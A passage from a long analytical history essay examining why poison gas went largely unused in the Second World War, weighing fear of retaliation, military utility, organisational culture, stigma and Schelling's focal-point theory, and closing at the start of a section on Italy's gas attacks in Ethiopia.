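Hitler discussed gas with his advisers on 15 May 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad. Otto Ambros, chief chemist of the industrial combine I.G. Farben, later described the meeting in testimony held by the Mazal Library. He flew to headquarters in East Prussia to attend. Armaments Minister Albert Speer and representatives of the General Staff were also there, and the discussion of gas took up the last hour or so.

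According to Speer's memoirs, as HistoryNet recounts them, Ambros first advised against mustard gas because the Allies could produce much more of it. Hitler was more interested in tabun, which he believed only Germany had. Ambros doubted this because scientists had described the chemistry decades earlier and I.G. Farben had patented the compound in 1937. Allied journals had also published nothing in the field since the war began, which suggested to him that Allied governments were keeping similar work secret.

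The inference was reasonable but wrong. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) reports that the Allies did not know Germany had nerve agents. According to an American Army textbook quoted there, German attacks with them "would have been devastating" and might have changed the war's outcome. The lack of inspection may therefore have helped to prevent gas warfare. Inspectors in Allied factories would have found no tabun, and Hitler would have learned that he had a monopoly. He would still have had to fear Allied mustard gas and bombers, so he might not have attacked even then.

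Frank Dinan, a chemist in Buffalo, has claimed that Ambros deliberately exaggerated what the Allies could do. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* presents this theory as startling and unproven. Ambros's own testimony counts against it. In the Nuremberg transcript on the history website PHDN, he takes credit for helping to prevent the use of a "terrible weapon" in August 1944, but also agrees that his advice had been objective. He does not claim in this passage that he deceived Hitler for humanity's sake, although he had a strong motive to tell the court so.

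The second episode came after the Allies landed in France. Ambros said that three senior Nazis, Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, wanted to use gas, and that he and Speer again opposed them. According to a University of Bristol page, Speer said after the war that "all sensible army people" had rejected gas as insane, because American air superiority would soon have brought catastrophe to German cities. Both men were protecting their reputations, and much of the evidence about Germany is what survivors chose to say afterwards. Bernstein (2015), writing about the atomic bomb, advises historians to give records from before Hiroshima much more weight than later claims when the two conflict.

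Factors other than fear of retaliation also held Germany back. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the latest agents were not available in deliverable form when war began. Early victories with conventional forces then made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials grew scarce. He says fear of retaliation significantly influenced "at least the armed forces", but concludes that Germany would have given gas less emphasis even without it.

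That phrase leaves room for doubt about Hitler himself, and Raymond Zilinskas, a chemical weapons specialist quoted by Hot Air, called the whole matter "a real mystery". Some writers attribute Hitler's restraint to his memory of being gassed in 1918, but he had no scruple about gassing Jews. His restraint is hardest to explain near the end of the war, when the Allies were already burning German cities and his government had no future to protect. The British feared in early 1945 that this would lead him to use gas. Germany may by then have lacked the aircraft or the organisation to deliver gas on a large scale, or Speer and the officers who expected to outlive the regime may have kept the proposal to use it from going further.

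### The American debate of 1945

General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on several occasions in 1945. After heavy losses at Iwo Jima, he proposed using it on Okinawa before the troops landed. He later explained that the gas was meant to drive the inhabitants to a remote part of the island and keep Japanese soldiers in their masks for about a week, leaving them too weak to resist strongly. He said the plan failed mainly because Britain opposed it, fearing that Germany, in its last weeks, might retaliate with gas in Europe. There is no record that he discussed the plan with Roosevelt.

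Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that danger. General Joseph Stilwell soon recommended using gas in the invasion of Japan, and thought the Army could avoid the stigma by attacking only military targets. On 29 May Marshall made the case for gas to Stimson and his assistant secretary, John McCloy. He suggested saturating pockets of Japanese resistance, possibly with mustard gas, to sicken the defenders "so that the fight would be taken out of them". He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flame-throwers. At the same meeting he opposed dropping the atomic bomb on a city without a warning. Bernstein reports that Stimson and McCloy showed no interest in the gas proposal and seemed uneasy about it.

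In his earlier American Heritage article, Bernstein counted McCloy among Marshall's supporters because McCloy wanted to reconsider the policy in case mounting casualties produced public pressure for gas. Both accounts can be right if McCloy was willing to study the question but not to endorse Marshall's answer. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" on Japan itself. According to *Chemical and Biological Warfare as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Chemical Warfare Service studied an attack on Tokyo that would have begun in the morning with thousands of phosgene bombs.

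In early June the Operations Division, which had turned Porter down in 1943, wrote a paper in favour of using gas. The division argued that gas would save American lives and that the British no longer had to fear German retaliation. It said Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but "only to a limited extent". The division conceded that using gas would weaken moral restraints, but thought this made no practical difference because it expected a future enemy to attack the United States with chemical and biological weapons on the first day of any war. It suggested that President Truman raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference and then with Chiang Kai-shek.

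Marshall sent the paper to the other service chiefs. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, answered sharply on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically barred first use. A year earlier, Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Leahy also condemned the atomic bombings in his memoirs, but no record shows him doing so before Hiroshima. His objection to gas is better evidence of his wartime beliefs, because he wrote it while the decision was still open. No reply from the Navy or the Army Air Forces survives, and both had earlier preferred other weapons for practical reasons.

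Public opinion was moving towards Marshall's position. Pollsters asked Americans whether they would approve of using gas against the Japanese if doing so would shorten the Pacific war. According to the National WWII Museum, 75 per cent disapproved in September 1944, 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June, after Okinawa. The Operations Division put support at nearly 40 per cent and believed that "a program of education" could overcome the remaining prejudice. A *Chicago Tribune* headline of 11 March 1945 read "You Can Cook Them with Gas". Time's *Blood Gas Morality* set the military advantages of gas against the country's reputation as "a civilized, humane nation".

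Respondents had to assume that gas would help, so those who opposed its use were willing to give up a military advantage. Their share fell by ten points in six months and by eleven in the next three. If the decline had continued at the later pace, opponents would have lost their majority in August, about three months before the planned invasion. Even so, more than half of the public still opposed using gas in June, although it had accepted the firebombing of Tokyo.

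### What fear of retaliation leaves unexplained

Officials who decided against using gas often gave fear of retaliation as the reason, and Handy and the British planners did so in internal papers that were not written to impress the public. Japanese commanders reasoned in the same way. A wartime American report quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz describes captured orders from July 1944 that told Japanese troops around Leyte, in the Philippines, not to use gas without a special order, because the Allies were ready for chemical warfare and Japan should give them no excuse to start it. The same army had used gas in China, whose government had to ask Washington to make threats on its behalf. This contrast is strong evidence for deterrence, since a general Japanese aversion to gas would have protected the Chinese as well.

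Weaker states may also have held back out of fear. *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime piece in The New Republic, suggested two possible reasons why Poland, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had not used gas to slow the German advance. They may have had too little gas to begin a contest with Germany, or Britain, which was exposed to air attack, may have asked its allies to refrain.

Price and Tannenwald emphasise the Pacific war as the counterexample, and they are nearly right that Japan could not retaliate. Prisoners told the Americans that Japanese units of company size and above carried toxic munitions, so Japan could have replied with some gas. But it had produced only about one ton for every eighteen American tons, and without control of the air it could not use gas effectively against American troops outside the home islands. Their argument fails for the period before Germany surrendered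 in May 1945 because they consider only retaliation by Japan. Handy feared retaliation by Germany, and Marshall remembered the British raising the same fear about using gas on Okinawa.

The argument is much stronger after 8 May. The Army judged that the remaining risk of retaliation, which was to civilians in Asia, was limited. The United States had the gas and the aircraft to deliver it, and its senior general wanted to use gas against an enemy dug into caves. Fear of retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't use it. The recorded obstacles were Roosevelt's pledge, which Leahy invoked; Stimson and McCloy's lack of enthusiasm; and the need to consult allies who might object. All three depended on governments having already treated gas as different from other weapons. American forces were using flame-throwers without an agreement between heads of government, but a briefing paper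 for Potsdam stated that a decision to start gas warfare "must be taken on the highest level".

Apparently no one asked Truman to decide whether to use gas. *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records that he met Marshall, Leahy, Stimson and McCloy on 18 June to review the campaign against Japan, but Bernstein concludes that Marshall probably never brought him the gas plan. The last three months of the war therefore show that the existing policy put the burden on those who wanted to change it, and that Marshall, despite his authority, did not press for a decision. They do not show that Truman considered gas and rejected it.

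Truman may not have needed to use gas yet. The invasion of Japan was due in November, its plans did not depend on gas, and Japan surrendered after the atomic bombings, before the invasion could begin. Bernstein points out that even Marshall called gas useful but never necessary. Bernstein judges that the damage to American prestige would have outweighed the military benefit in mid-1945, but that Truman, who was less committed than Roosevelt to avoiding gas, might have given in if the fighting had continued into the winter. On this evidence, the stigma could restrain for three months a government that had little fear of retaliation and other ways to win. The evidence does not show whether that restraint would have lasted through an invasion, because the war ended first.

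## Whether gas went unused because armed forces had little use for it

If gas had been a poor weapon, armies would have left it alone without any treaty. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, have a maxim that states ban only useless weapons, which Price and Tannenwald set out to refute. If the maxim were true of gas, the gain from a violation (g in the earlier inequality) would have been so small that the Geneva Protocol had nothing to restrain. The long record of non-use would then give little reason to hope that a ban would restrain the use of anything that armed forces badly want.

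### The drawbacks of gas

The usefulness of gas depends on the weather. John Pancake, a professor who had attended a naval school of chemical and biological warfare in 1958, wrote in a letter printed in American Heritage's *Poison Gas* that such weapons need reasonably clear weather and almost no wind.

Troops can also protect themselves against gas far more cheaply than against shells. The military historian Bret Devereaux makes this point, which he takes from the biologist Matthew Meselson, in a 2020 essay on his blog, ACOUP's *Collections*. He puts the price of a modern American mask with filters at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, compared with perhaps $700 for a rifle. No armour that a soldier can carry will protect against a one-ton bomb. A rich country can even protect its civilians from gas, as Britain did in the Second World War by handing out masks.

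An attacker needs a great deal of gas to cause mass casualties. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, where packed carriages gave them nearly ideal conditions. They killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. Devereaux reckons that an army would need tons of sarin to cause mass casualties among troops in the open. Most nerve agents are expensive and do not keep for long. Mustard gas is cheaper and stores well, but it takes even larger quantities and lingers on ground the attacker wants to cross.

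Several wartime commanders shared this low opinion. Admiral Ernest King, the US chief of naval operations, said that, weight for weight, "no service chemical is considered to offer as great effectiveness as high explosive". According to American Heritage, the leaders of the Army Air Forces had come to much the same view. Their chief, General Henry Arnold, turned down a plan to starve Japan partly by spraying mustard gas on its rice fields. One of his aides explained that the same effort would achieve more against targets where the damage would be quicker and more certain. The British planners who answered Churchill in 1944 also preferred ordinary bombing.

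All these officers compared gas with the weapons they already had. Gas could kill people and still be a poor use of an aircraft that could carry explosives instead. But the officers had a stake in the comparison, because the air leaders had staked their service's future on bombing and the Navy had its own plan to defeat Japan by bombing and blockade.

### Gas on static fronts

Devereaux uses these drawbacks to build a theory of which armies use gas. He borrows the idea of a "modern system" of fighting from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Armies developed this system to survive the firepower of the First World War. Troops spread out, hide and keep moving, and junior officers make decisions on the spot. The method requires expensive vehicles and radios, long training and a government that trusts its officers. Armies that lack any of these fall back on trenches and sieges, and Devereaux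 calls such armies static.

A mobile army gets little from gas. Equally modern opponents have masks and sealed vehicles, and contaminated ground slows the army's own attack. Against a static opponent, a mobile army doesn't need gas because it can win with precise bombs and fast manoeuvre. American, British and Iraqi forces, for example, took less than two months to clear the Iraqi city of Fallujah in 2004, while the fighting in Aleppo during the Syrian civil war lasted four years.

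Gas is more attractive when both armies are static or the target is unprotected. Iraq turned to gas in the 1980s after its attempt at a war of movement against Iran failed. In Syria, the government was short of modern bombs, so its practical alternative to gas was often a barrel filled with explosives and scrap metal. The journalist Zach Dorfman describes a similar pattern in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018). After 1918, he writes, gas disappeared from wars between great powers and appeared in regional and unequal ones, where the weakest people were the most likely victims.

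Devereaux also points out that the United States, Russia, China and India accepted the ban on chemical weapons but stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The American and Russian governments went on to destroy their stocks of chemical weapons and the means of making more. He concludes that states made these choices on the basis of effectiveness, not morality, and that chemical warfare would come "screaming back" if someone invented an agent that defeated protective equipment.

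The pattern of use since 1945 supports Devereaux. The destruction of stockpiles is weaker evidence, because a government that expected moral or diplomatic reasons to keep it from ever using gas would also see little point in storing it. Devereaux counts lost diplomatic support and the reluctance of one's own soldiers among the disadvantages of gas. Those disadvantages exist largely because people regard gas as worse than other weapons, so his account of its usefulness partly depends on the stigma he dismisses.

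### Officers who wanted gas

Many officers thought gas was a good weapon. Price and Tannenwald say that military establishments assessed it favourably on many occasions. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) quotes US Brigadier General Alden Waitt, who called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who had been gassed in the First World War, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, declared gas one of the most humane weapons and the most effective at ending a war.

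The Pacific war in 1945 is hard to explain with Devereaux's theory. The American army was rich, highly mechanised and in control of the air, but it was still losing thousands of men to defenders in caves. By his theory it should have had no use for gas, yet Marshall, MacArthur and Stilwell all wanted it. Masks would not have defeated Marshall's plan for Okinawa either, because the plan relied on the Japanese wearing them.

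In *Poison Gas*, Bernstein replied to Pancake's letter about wind and weather. He accepted that the practical problems were serious and thought they might have influenced Churchill's advisers. But he found no sign that they worried Marshall or MacArthur, perhaps because the generals planned to drop the gas from aircraft well before their infantry advanced. The heads of the Chemical Warfare Service were at least as confident, and Bernstein could not say why they were so keen when more junior specialists were wary. It may have been because the service's importance depended on the weapon. Marshall had no such stake, so his opinion counts for more, although he had never seen his plan tried.

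Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation mattered much in the Second World War. He argues that the combatants were already doing their worst, and that Stalin would hardly have held back a weapon that could win the war when German troops were close to Moscow. But the American and British staffs who advised against gas did cite retaliation. They could think that gas would be useful on one beach and still expect a general gas war to leave their side worse off. In that case, low utility and fear of retaliation are parts of a single calculation, since even moderate retaliation can outweigh the gain from a weapon that offers only a modest advantage.

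### Whether the stigma made gas less useful

A weapon can also be of little use because nobody has worked on it. Price points out that most weapons are flawed when they first appear, and that armies then improve them, combine them with other tactics and find the situations that suit them. He argues that the prohibition cut this process short for gas. On this view, if an officer found gas impractical in 1940, this was partly because his service had not trained or planned for it for two decades.

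The First World War limits this argument. By 1918, armies had fired gas in enormous barrages, and Price himself says that many soldiers had grudgingly come to accept it as one more modern weapon. Yet gas had not broken the deadlock in the trenches. Devereaux credits tanks and new infantry tactics with breaking it. Gas had therefore disappointed armies that were using it freely, before the Geneva Protocol existed.

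Work on gas also continued after the Protocol. Germany developed nerve agents, and the United States and the Soviet Union stockpiled chemical weapons during the Cold War. Devereaux says that both superpowers looked for a good battlefield use for these weapons and had largely stopped expecting to find one by the end of the Cold War. He admits that his evidence on Soviet doctrine is thin because he does not read Russian. The search suggests that the stigma did not end research, but it may have kept gas out of the ordinary training and war plans through which an army learns what a weapon can do.

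Armed forces were poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939 for several reasons. The US Army was short of money for nearly everything between the wars, so the small budget of its chemical service does not by itself prove moral disapproval. Legro attributes Germany's declining interest in gas partly to the speed of its conventional victories, a cause unrelated to stigma. Because gas had both a bad reputation and real defects as a weapon, we cannot tell from this case alone how much the prohibition contributed to its non-use.

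### Three rules in one war

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) therefore compares the gas rule with two others that governments discussed between the wars, one to protect merchant ships from submarines and one to protect civilians from bombing. During the Second World War, the submarine rule collapsed almost at once, the restraint on bombing lasted some months, and the gas rule held.

Legro measures the strength of a norm in three ways. Specificity is how clearly it defines what is forbidden. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived challenges, including whether violators faced consequences. Concordance is how widely states accept it. The table shows how the three rules rated on these measures when war broke out in 1939.

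| Rule | Specificity | Durability | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Detailed, but open to dispute over armed ships | Germany broke earlier rules on a large scale in the First World War; governments restated them in 1930 and 1936 | All the major naval powers had accepted it |
| Bombing of civilians | Vague, with no settled definition of a military target | Attacking air forces had ignored it in Spain and China | No binding treaty on air warfare |
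| Use of gas | Simple, apart from doubts about tear gas | Italy had broken it in Ethiopia, and Japan in China | Most major powers, but not the United States or Japan |

The submarine rule, the London Protocol of 1936, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was close enough to assure the safety of the people in them in the current sea and weather. Germany accepted the protocol the same year. Jurists at The Hague had drafted rules in 1923 that forbade bombing raids meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never brought them into force.

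If strong norms restrained states and weak ones did not, the bombing rule should have failed first, and the submarine rule should have lasted at least as long as the ban on gas. Instead, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war. The captain had acted against orders, but the German navy soon loosened them step by step. The norm account is right about gas but wrong about the order in which the other two rules failed.

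A strategic account predicts that a state will break a rule when it expects to gain from doing so. This account fits submarine warfare well. Britain depended on imports by sea, so Germany had much to gain from sinking merchant ships. Britain had far fewer German ships to attack and much more to lose. The account fits bombing less well. British leaders feared that the German air force was stronger and that their own cities were exposed, which should have made them cautious. Yet in May 1940 Britain sent bombers against industrial targets in the Ruhr, before Germany began its bombing campaign against London.

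Legro's own explanation is organisational culture. Germany's submarine service had prepared for a war on trade, so it pressed for freedom to sink ships. The Royal Navy was built around the battleship and thought of submarines mainly as a weapon against warships. British submarines kept to the rule until the Norwegian campaign of April 1940. The positions were reversed in the air, where the Royal Air Force justified its independence by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared largely to support the army. Neither country's army had made gas central to its way of fighting, and neither used it against the other.

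Legro concludes that organisational culture fits what states did more often than the strength of the norm or the strategic situation does. In his account, unlike Devereaux's, a military service's beliefs about a weapon's usefulness can matter more than its actual performance, so the service may neglect a weapon that would have helped it or keep relying on one that does not.

The comparison has few cases, and they are not independent. All three rules were tested in the same war by many of the same governments, and one side's breach changed what the other side did next. The verdicts also depend on how historians describe events. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. If those attacks count as breaches of the rule on civilians, the restraint on bombing lasted "months" only between Britain and Germany, and the German air force looks less restrained than we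 would expect from its culture. With so few cases, changing one verdict can change which account fits them better.

American submarines are another difficulty for the culture account. Their crews had trained mainly to attack warships, so the account would predict restraint toward merchant ships. But the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A historian who already knows what a service did may also too easily find a culture that fits.

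Price and Tannenwald's argument about readiness also applies here, because the stigma may have helped make the armies indifferent to gas. The submarine rule is more informative on this point. It was clear, widely accepted and backed by public anger at the sinkings of the First World War, but it did not stop Germany's submarine arm from planning around attacks on trade. If the stigma did keep gas out of the armies' plans, that was easier to do, because no major combat arm in 1939 depended on gas for its main job.

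## How stigma and a clear line can restrain states

The ban on gas carried a stigma and also had a clear boundary, and the two restrain states in different ways. A stigma restrains a government when its officials, voters or allies would think worse of it for using the weapon. A clear line can restrain even a government without that worry, because it wants the enemy to respect some limit and only one limit is obvious to both sides. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road without thinking the other side immoral. Cruelty to prisoners carries a stigma but has no clear line, because nearly everyone condemns it but people disagree about where harsh treatment becomes cruel.

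### How gas acquired its stigma

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the properties of gas did not make its stigma inevitable. He explains the stigma by the accidents and struggles that produced it, an approach to moral rules that he takes from Nietzsche and Foucault and calls genealogy.

One of the accidents was the Hague declaration of 1899. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed on the later bans without it, because diplomats could present each new ban as repeating an old one. The Geneva conference of 1925 held that it had no authority to create a new rule against gas, only to reaffirm an existing one. Luck also played a part at Washington, where the proposal by the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, met no stiff opposition. If it had, he would have settled for the same limits on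 gas as on other weapons.

Lobbyists for gas also helped its opponents by mistake. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the two countries' chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so both groups greatly exaggerated the danger of new gases. Hardly anyone contradicted these claims, because campaigners against gas were spreading the same fears. The public responded by demanding a ban. By 1926 members of the US Chemical Warfare Service were giving much milder assessments, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

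Gas also became a mark of "uncivilised" conduct. The Hague declaration applied only in wars between its parties, which Price and Tannenwald see as members of an emerging club of "civilised" states. States found it harder to treat the use of gas against another member as ordinary warfare. But the same idea made it easier to excuse using gas against outsiders. When Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve "the rank of a civilized nation".

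Price and Tannenwald judge the strength of the stigma partly by how violators explain themselves. In 1915 Germany openly defended its use of chlorine as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with shells. In the 1920s Senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would make Americans stab and shoot "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them with gas for an hour. When Italy and Iraq later used gas, neither claimed that it was humane, and Iraq denied for years that it had used gas at all.

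These excuses show what a government expects other people to believe, but they are weaker evidence of restraint because both governments had used the gas.

Price may also overstate the role of accident. He mentions in his notes that during the Crimean War the British rejected a plan to use choking smoke from ships because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. At The Hague, an American delegate noticed "a certain disposition" to "attach odium" to his country's opposition to the ban. Both episodes came before the first gas shell, so the conferences and the lobbyists may have strengthened an older dislike of poison and suffocation.

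### Why gas was a separate threshold

Price and Tannenwald argue that the deterrent effect of retaliation on gas use depended on the taboo, although scholars usually present the two as rival explanations. Fear of retaliation did not stop either side from burning cities, and gas would not necessarily have done more harm than a firestorm, so the amount of harm can't explain why the threat worked only for gas. Price and Tannenwald attribute the difference to decades of public condemnation and legal prohibition.

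They conclude that the taboo was "a necessary condition" for the limited use of gas. By this they mean that states would have used more of it without the taboo, even if other causes also held them back.

The argument leaves out differences in what each side hoped to gain. The same fear could have restrained governments from using gas but not from bombing because they expected to gain more from bombing. Even if restraint did depend on a special threshold for gas, people could have recognised that threshold without thinking gas especially wicked.

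### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how such a threshold could work without moral feeling. He considered enemies who would both prefer a limited war to an unlimited one but cannot negotiate the limits. Each will stop at a limit only if it expects the other to stop there too, and each knows the other is making the same guess. They can therefore coordinate only on a focal point, a limit that stands out to both.

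He gives the example of a bargainer who has demanded 60 per cent. The bargainer can retreat to 50 and hold firm there because it is an obvious place to stop, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

Enemies who were not talking could settle on "no gas" because each side would guess that the other had the same limit in mind. In theory, they could have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Schelling grants that some of these rules might have made sense, and that many might have favoured neither side. But to allow some gas, the enemies would have had to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances, which they could not do without talking. They also had reason to get it right the first time, because a failed attempt might have spoiled the chance of agreeing on any limit.

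Schelling proposed an exercise to make the idea of an obvious limit less vague. Using nuclear weapons as his example, he asked people to imagine each writing down a limit separately and winning a prize only if everyone wrote the same one. He predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others, and that few people who wrote anything else would. The exercise shows which limits people can agree on without conferring, but Schelling did not claim that it proves those limits will hold in a war.

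A focal point restrains a government because the limit may collapse once broken, and the two sides may not find another in time. Schelling wrote that "the authority is in the expectations themselves". *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes extracts from his later book *Arms and Influence* that apply this idea to the Geneva Protocol. Schelling thought the treaty gave both sides an agreement that they could keep if they chose, "under pain of reciprocity", but he did not think the treaty itself explained why gas went unused. He compares using a ready-made convention to using a standard contract for buying a house, which leaves less to negotiate.

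Each theory can explain much of the evidence for the other. Price can attribute the special fear of gas to the stigma. Schelling suggests that public opinion and ethical standards may influence bargainers largely by directing them to the same outcome, so he can treat the stigma as something that helps states coordinate. The theories are easier to tell apart in the situations below, where they predict different behaviour.

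| Situation | If stigma restrains | If a clear line restrains |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy cannot retaliate | Restraint can continue | Little reason for restraint, except to keep the line for later wars |
| Nobody else will find out | Officials may still refuse | No reason for restraint |
| The enemy uses the weapon first | Some reluctance remains | Restraint towards that enemy can end |
| The weapon has a mild form | People object to it less | Even the mild form is a problem, because an exception blurs the line |

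The evidence from the Second World War is mixed. Churchill had little moral objection to gas, so his public offer of mutual restraint in 1942 fits Schelling's theory. American restraint towards Japan after Germany's surrender fits the stigma explanation better, because Japan could do little to retaliate.

### White phosphorus, tear gas and herbicides

A prohibition may be clear in central cases but disputed in others, which weakens it in two ways, as the earlier arithmetic shows. With δ = 0.9, L = 1 and certain detection, a violator expects to lose 9. If the enemy sees the act but has only a 10 per cent chance of treating it as a breach, the expected loss falls to 0.9, and a gain of 1 is enough to tempt a government without scruples. Lawful acts also become riskier. If the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a lawful weapon for a banned one, using it brings an expected loss of 0.45.

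The British chiefs of staff feared such a mistake when Eisenhower planned to use white phosphorus on D-Day. Christensen (2016), in *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law*, finds no significant disagreement among lawyers today that it falls outside the treaty definitions of poison and poisonous gas. But Lawfare's *The Jus in Bello of White Phosphorus* notes that people still often call it a chemical weapon. If people who have time to read the treaties make this mistake, a German officer on a beach in 1944 could have made it too. A correct British legal opinion would not have prevented retaliation if the German government disagreed with it.

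Tear gas caused a longer dispute, partly because the Protocol exists in two languages. The English text bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which includes tear gas. The French text says *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other", so a government can argue that tear gas is not covered because it is not similar to chlorine or mustard gas.

During the Vietnam War, American forces used tear gas against enemy soldiers and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* records that the US government maintained that neither was chemical warfare. It could point out that police used tear gas on their own citizens and farmers used weedkillers. Critics replied that American troops were using tear gas to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels into the fire of other weapons. Soldiers under attack may also be unable to tell quickly whether a gas is lethal.

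In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the Geneva Protocol covered chemicals used in war for their toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. SIPRI recounts that the US government had just reviewed its policy and decided to renounce the first use of chemical weapons and seek ratification of the Protocol. But President Nixon wanted the Senate to accept that the Protocol did not ban tear gas and herbicides, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would not proceed on those terms.

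President Ford broke the deadlock by keeping the American legal interpretation but giving up most of the disputed uses as national policy. His Executive Order 11850 of 1975 renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation on American bases and around their immediate perimeters. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew. The United States ratified the Protocol that year.

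The dispute had delayed ratification by about five years, but the line against lethal gas held in Vietnam. This is only a weak test of whether a dispute over where the line falls can start a gas war, because North Vietnam had no comparable means of replying with gas. The settlement also contained several exceptions that enemies could hardly have reached by guessing, since silent bargaining, as Schelling writes in the passages on Isegoria, leaves "little room for fine print". Ford, by contrast, had lawyers and several months, and he did not need an enemy's consent.

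### Whether the taboo account is circular

Explaining restraint by a taboo can easily become circular. A scholar notices that states did not use gas, infers that they had a taboo and then uses the taboo to explain why they did not use gas. To avoid this, the scholar needs evidence of the taboo other than the non-use itself, preferably from before the period of non-use.

Some evidence of this kind exists. The remark about "odium" at The Hague came before there were gas shells to refrain from using. Germany gave chemical weapons low priority partly because of legal restraints, according to a postwar study cited in Price's notes. The American polls of 1944 and 1945 measured opinion directly.

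The wartime article *Should we gas the Japs?* argued for using gas on Japanese troops and blamed "world-wide public revulsion" for the failure to use it. Its author opposed the taboo and so had no wish to exaggerate its strength. But the author also had a reason to blame public feeling and to leave out the threat of German retaliation and the doubts of American commanders.

The non-use of chemical weapons also helped to create the taboo against them. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker argued that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them. Price notes that nobody present knew why Germany had held back. The restraint of 1945, whatever caused it, can therefore help to explain the stigma of 1990, so it would be circular to explain that restraint by the later stigma.

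Price and Tannenwald refuse to divide the credit for restraint between the norm and factors such as retaliation or poor preparation, because they think those factors may have mattered only in the context of the norm. They may be right, but this makes their account harder to test. If every rival cause counts as an effect of the norm, no evidence about rival causes can count against their account.

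The idea of civilised conduct is similarly flexible. It can explain why Italy gassed Ethiopians while European armies did not gas one another. But we should then expect gas to have been used in the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and in the American war against Japan, where Price says racist propaganda had made gas more acceptable to the public. Price and Tannenwald count the non-use of gas in all three wars as evidence for the taboo. They could answer that the norm had come to protect more people by then, but they would need evidence for this other than the non-use itself.

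They also acknowledge that they did not study "noncases", where no taboo developed. Both sides in the First World War would have gained by giving up machine guns, but no taboo against them appeared. This supports the paper's argument that a taboo does not arise simply because it would be useful. To test whether stigma is necessary for restraint, researchers could look for a different kind of noncase, in which states left a useful weapon unused for decades even though it carried no stigma.

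Private records could also weaken the case that the taboo restrained states, if they showed that officials treated gas like any other weapon and rejected it only because bombs worked better. The British planners' advice of 1944 comes close to this, although the planners also feared retaliation. The American records of 1945 support the narrower claim that the stigma put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use gas. It remains unproven that the stigma was necessary for the whole pattern of non-use.

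### When leaders will consider the unthinkable

*Unthinkable and Tragic*, a 2013 article in the journal *International Organization*, offers a psychological explanation of how a taboo might affect a leader's decision. It builds on research into sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits such as money. Proposing such a trade provokes outrage, and even thinking about it can feel shameful. But when two sacred values conflict, people see the choice as tragic and are willing to weigh one against the other.

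This suggests that leaders will refuse to consider using gas merely because it is convenient, but may consider it to save their country or many of their soldiers. Churchill's 1940 plans to use gas against an invasion fit this pattern, as do Marshall's proposal after Iwo Jima and the fall in American opposition to gas as casualties mounted.

Leaders who only weighed costs and benefits would also become more willing to use gas as its benefits rose, so these cases don't show which explanation is right. The two explanations differ more when the stakes are modest. A calculating leader should become slightly more willing to use gas as the military gain rises, while a leader with a taboo should refuse even to discuss it until the choice begins to look tragic.

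If the psychological account is right, the reluctance s in the earlier inequality can change. If impending defeat raises the gain from 2 to 3, the reluctance needed to resist it also rises by 1, just as leaders have found a sacred reason to set their reluctance aside. A clear line may not restrain them either, because leaders who expect to soon lose everything have less to fear from the end of mutual restraint.

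## Where the ban on gas was broken and what violators paid

Most governments that have used gas since 1925 did so when their survival was not at stake, as Italy did in Ethiopia and Egypt did in Yemen. Both used it against opponents who had none, and other states did little in response.

### Four wars before the Chemical Weapons Convention

Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) cites Soviet estimates that gas caused 15,000 of the 50,000 Ethiopian casualties. Mustard gas burns exposed skin, and many Ethiopians went barefoot. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, so the breach was clear. Foreign Red Cross doctors treated the burns, and Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in person.

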